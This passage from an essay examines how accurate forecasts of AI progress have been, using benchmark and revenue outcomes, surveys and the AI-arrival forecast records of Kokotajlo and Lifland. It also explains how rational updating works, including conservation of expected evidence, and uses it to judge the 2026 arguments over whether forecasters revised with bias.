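The individual results varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted that AI would improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty curve on the scenario's website. Whether progress matched the forecast or fell short of it therefore depends on which curve counts as the prediction.

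By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at roughly 70–90%. They had new data, but they had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had been one of the clear misses.

A pace below 1 is consistent with Kokotajlo's forecast, because the scenario put AGI in 2027, his most likely year, while his median was 2028. Counting from April 2025 to the middle of each year, AGI was 2.2 years away in the scenario and 3.2 years away by his median. His median therefore implied progress at about 70% of the scenario's pace, close to what he and Lifland later measured. The match counts in his favour, but it doesn't test whether the rest of his distribution was too narrow or too wide.

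The average also hides AI's effect on the speed of AI research, which is probably the measure that matters most for the arrival date. In February 2026 this measure was behind the scenario, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its level in early 2025. In November they judged it five months ahead.

#### A survey of 421 forecasters

Authors who grade their own scenario choose what to count, and a survey with fixed questions leaves less room for that. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, began asking people for predictions about 2025, and Epoch AI later reviewed the answers of 421 forecasters. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, under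 the demanding definition that covers every task.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
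| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on two of the five tests and badly on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a months-old starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many people expected revenue to double or triple, so starting from the corrected figure would have given a forecast of at most about $19 billion, which was still far too low.

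The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for AI acting on its own. OpenAI raised all three. The squared errors of these medians are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, for an average of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill.

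#### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

Benjamin Todd's comparison from October 2026, which includes his own forecasts, found that nearly everyone except company leaders had expected slower progress. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel from August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most other panelists predicted lower scores than he did on both tests. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was $100 billion by July.

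The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. His logarithmic score is 2.66, whereas a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.69.

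Company leaders did better. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for the next six months took six to eighteen months to happen. This suggests they were right about the direction of progress, but their dates weren't well calibrated, since the predictions came true up to a year late.

The outcome fell inside Todd's stated range in three of his five formal forecasts and came much sooner in the other two. He blames both misses largely on his uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He had often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Because the five questions depend on a single trend, the results are much weaker evidence about his forecasting than five independent tests would be.

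Forecasters in an earlier tournament made the same error. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022, on 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both expected too little progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters were further off on AI, despite their strong general forecasting records.

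#### From test scores to an arrival date

A forecaster who accurately predicts AI test scores has shown that they know how fast AI is improving, but the arrival date also depends on how far AI has to go. Suppose two people both correctly predict that an index of AI abilities will rise 15 points a year. If one thinks the milestone is 20 points away and the other thinks it is 150, the first expects it in 16 months and the second in 10 years. Next year's index result cannot show which of them is right, because they both predict the same result.

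In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. Epoch AI points out that a major disagreement between Lifland and Erdil is more about what the tests mean than about what the scores will be. The tasks in RE-Bench, for instance, give quick and clear feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once.

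Revenue and effects on research are closer to the milestone than test scores, so they should get more weight, even though they are harder to measure. But they aren't decisive either. Todd correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, but so did most other forecasters, including many with far later dates for AGI.

### What today's forecast implies about tomorrow's

Scores compare a forecast with the world. Another check compares a forecaster with their own earlier self. For any fixed claim A, such as "TED-AI arrives by the end of 2035", today's credence must equal the average of the credences that the forecaster expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

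P(A) today = sum over i of (chance of ending up with credence Pᵢ) × Pᵢ

People call this the conservation of expected evidence, or the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper that uses it to test language models, treats it as the defining feature of rational updating. If a forecaster at 40% expects, on average, to be at 60% next year, they have grounds for saying 60% now.

The rule applies only to the average revision, so a forecaster can still expect to revise in a particular direction. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) gives the example of someone who sees an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. If it is, they will put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their credence today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. It will probably rise, but they shouldn't raise it now, because the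 80% chance of an 8-point rise is balanced by a 20% chance of a 32-point fall.

#### Why the median can drift

The rule doesn't apply to a median arrival year, because a median is not a credence in a fixed claim. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2027 thinks the milestone, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. The table shows what they should expect after one year if they learn only whether the milestone has arrived.

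| | Start of 2027 | If it arrives in 2027 (5%) | If it doesn't (95%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2035 | 37.0% | 100% | 33.7% | 37.0% |
| Median | 2040 | 2027 | 2041 | about 2040 |

The average median hardly moves over one year, but it shifts over ten. There is a 60% chance that nothing will have arrived after ten years, in which case the median would be 2050. If we count the actual arrival year as the median in the other cases, the average is about 2042, two years later than today's median. The chance of arrival by the end of 2035 still averages 37%.

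Before the milestone arrives, anyone reading a forecaster's record sees only cases in which it hasn't arrived. In those cases, this forecaster's median moves one year later every year, even without bias or new arguments. A critic who wants to show that a forecaster keeps pushing the date back should look at the probability of arrival by a fixed year and allow for the fall that waiting alone would cause.

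#### How far a credence can move

The rule also limits how likely a forecaster should think a large increase in their credence is. Carlsmith explains that they should give at most a 1/x chance to their credence in a claim ever growing to x times its current level. Someone at 10% should give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 20%, and at most a 20% chance to ever reaching 50%.

A forecaster should also rarely move back and forth between the same two probabilities many times. One of Carlsmith's readers worked out that going from 20% to 30% and back ten times should have had a probability of less than half a percent in advance, because each rise can have a probability of at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8.

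### Two forecasters' records

Few people have left a record long enough to examine this way. AI Futures Project collected Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past medians for AGI, and the last row of the table adds the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | unknown |
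| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

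(Where there is no new statement, the table repeats the last one.)

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 is a guess based on the 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 that he entered on Metaculus, and his 2050 is based on a 40% chance by 2040. The statements also concern different milestones.

Kokotajlo's median moved 43 years earlier between 2018 and 2022. It moved so far because his early curve was very flat after 2040, where a change of a few percentage points can move the median by decades. The change looks smaller when measured by his credence in arrival by 2040. He gave that 30% in 2018. His curve from January 2026 gave 76% by January 2037, so his credence for 2040 had grown by a factor of at least 2.5. By the 1/x rule, in 2018 he should have given at most about a 40% chance to an increase that large.

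From December 2022 to January 2026 his median moved about three and a half years later. Waiting could explain nearly all of that. The median was four and a half years away in December 2022, and if he had thought the yearly risk was constant, it would still have been four and a half years away in January 2026. That would have put it in the summer of 2030, and his actual median was December 2030. He gave a different explanation at the time. He kept 2027 for two years and then moved to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic had convinced him, though he suspected that a slowdown in one kind of AI training had made him readier to accept it. Waiting alone would also have moved his median less if he had thought the risk rose steeply towards 2027. Still, the later dates are no sign that he had been resisting the evidence.

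Lifland's median moved four years later between April and November 2025, more than the passage of time can explain. He attributes this mostly to corrections to one model and early results from another. His earlier movement, towards sooner arrival, was larger. In 2021 he gave a little over 10% to transformative AI (TAI) by 2036, partly because he assumed that people who work on AI safety lean towards early dates. In July 2022, after AI had beaten his forecasts on two tests, he gave about 20%. By January 2026 he gave more than 50% to AGI by 2036. Ignoring the change of milestone, in 2021 he should have given such a rise only about a one in five chance, so it is surprising but doesn't show that he forecast badly.

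Lifland writes that he forgets exactly why his median went from 2050 to 2038, though faster progress than he expected was probably part of it, and he also forgets why it then went to 2035. Those two revisions account for fifteen of the 29 years by which his median moved between 2021 and April 2025, and nobody can now check whether the evidence justified them.

#### Could a statistical test find bias?

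*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses a test that Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed from the conservation rule. A forecaster's movement is the sum of the squared changes in their credence p. Their uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence. If movement is larger on average than the fall in uncertainty, the forecaster is overreacting.

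Lifland's credences for 2036, taken as 10%, 20% and 50%, give a movement of 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. His uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.25, so his movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.26. This excess may suggest overreaction but doesn't establish it, because anyone who starts at 10% and hears good evidence for early arrival will pass through 50% on the way up and show the same excess at that point. Movement and the fall in uncertainty have to match only on average over many records. Records from a hundred forecasters would help less than it seems, because most forecasters follow the same news and their credences move together.

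The records are also inexact. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this test and a related one to a simulated rational agent and found that errors in measuring the agent's beliefs made it appear to overreact. A median reconstructed years later from a podcast remark contains a lot of this error.

### Bias, or a run of evidence?

In November 2026, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, critics objected to how people were revising their forecasts. Tadepalli called the updates "suspiciously asymmetric", pointing to how strongly people had reacted to the report. Mowshowitz thought many of the updates were late. They seemed to him to make up for an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace, and he asked what anyone had expected METR to find inside Anthropic.

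Tadepalli's complaint doesn't fit the two best records. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about four years later, before both moved earlier in 2026. In August 2025, Greenblatt also moved his dates later. The AI Futures Project opened its April 2026 update with a reminder that it had promised to move its forecasts in both directions.

One large jump towards early arrival isn't suspicious if the forecaster had been making small moves the other way. Suppose a forecaster gives early arrival a 40% chance, and sees a 10% chance that a dramatic report will come out this quarter and raise that to 70%. If no report comes, they should drop to about 37%. A forecaster who jumps when the report appears, but never made those small reductions in the quiet quarters, will end up with too high a probability. So will one who counts METR's report but ignores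 evidence on the other side, such as Google DeepMind's recovery.

The conservation rule makes Mowshowitz's complaint precise. Suppose that in October someone saw an 80% chance that METR would confirm a large acceleration, and would give SAR in 2027 a 50% chance if it did and 20% if it didn't. Their October forecast should then have been 44% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20%). If it was 30% and rose to 50% in November, 14 of those 20 points were overdue. The complaint is weaker against the AI Futures Project, because its August model had made METR's result very unlikely. But Anthropic's own estimate of a speed-up came out between the group's August and November forecasts, and the group published nothing in between, so nobody can tell when its members changed their minds.

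The two complaints are compatible, because people can react too late and then too much. Mowshowitz himself worried that some were overreacting. One way to overreact is to count the same evidence repeatedly. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who watches one person after another announce a new belief and shifts their own a little each time. If those people all changed their minds for the same reason, the observer has counted that reason many times and should undo some of the shift instead of expecting more in the same direction.

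#### What would tell them apart

A long run of updates in one direction is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Suppose each month's news has a 70% chance of pointing towards the truth. The chance that five months in a row all point the same way is then 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or 17%, compared with 6% for five tosses of a fair coin, so even a perfectly rational forecaster will have such runs fairly often. The essay on updating all the way describes another case, in which a credence rises slowly for years because each uneventful month slightly favours one outcome, though a single unlikely event could bring it down at once.

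A run of news in one direction should, however, make more of the same less surprising. After five months of news pointing to early arrival, a forecaster who began at 50% should be at almost 99%, and a sixth such month should hardly move them. If the sixth month surprises them as much as the earlier ones did, they have learned too little from those months. On this test, the forecasts of AI progress look worse than the two men's medians do. Superforecasters underestimated progress in 2022, and the LEAP panel's superforecasters, some of whom may be the same people, did so again from 2025. One persistent trend could have misled both groups, so this doesn't prove that they learned too little, but a third round of errors in the same direction would be hard to attribute to luck. Todd says that he corrected his method at the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

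Forecasters would provide the clearest evidence by writing down, before a result is known, how likely they think each possible outcome is and what they would believe after it. Readers could then check that these beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, average to the current forecast. Later, they could see whether the forecaster moved as far as they had said they would in both directions. November's arguments were hard to settle partly because few people had done this before METR's report came out.

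Carlsmith warns against taking consistency too far. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. When he gave the first estimate, he should have thought an increase that large had less than a 50% chance of happening. He suspects that his first estimate was wrong. A forecaster in that position should report the number they now believe, even if it makes the old one look bad.
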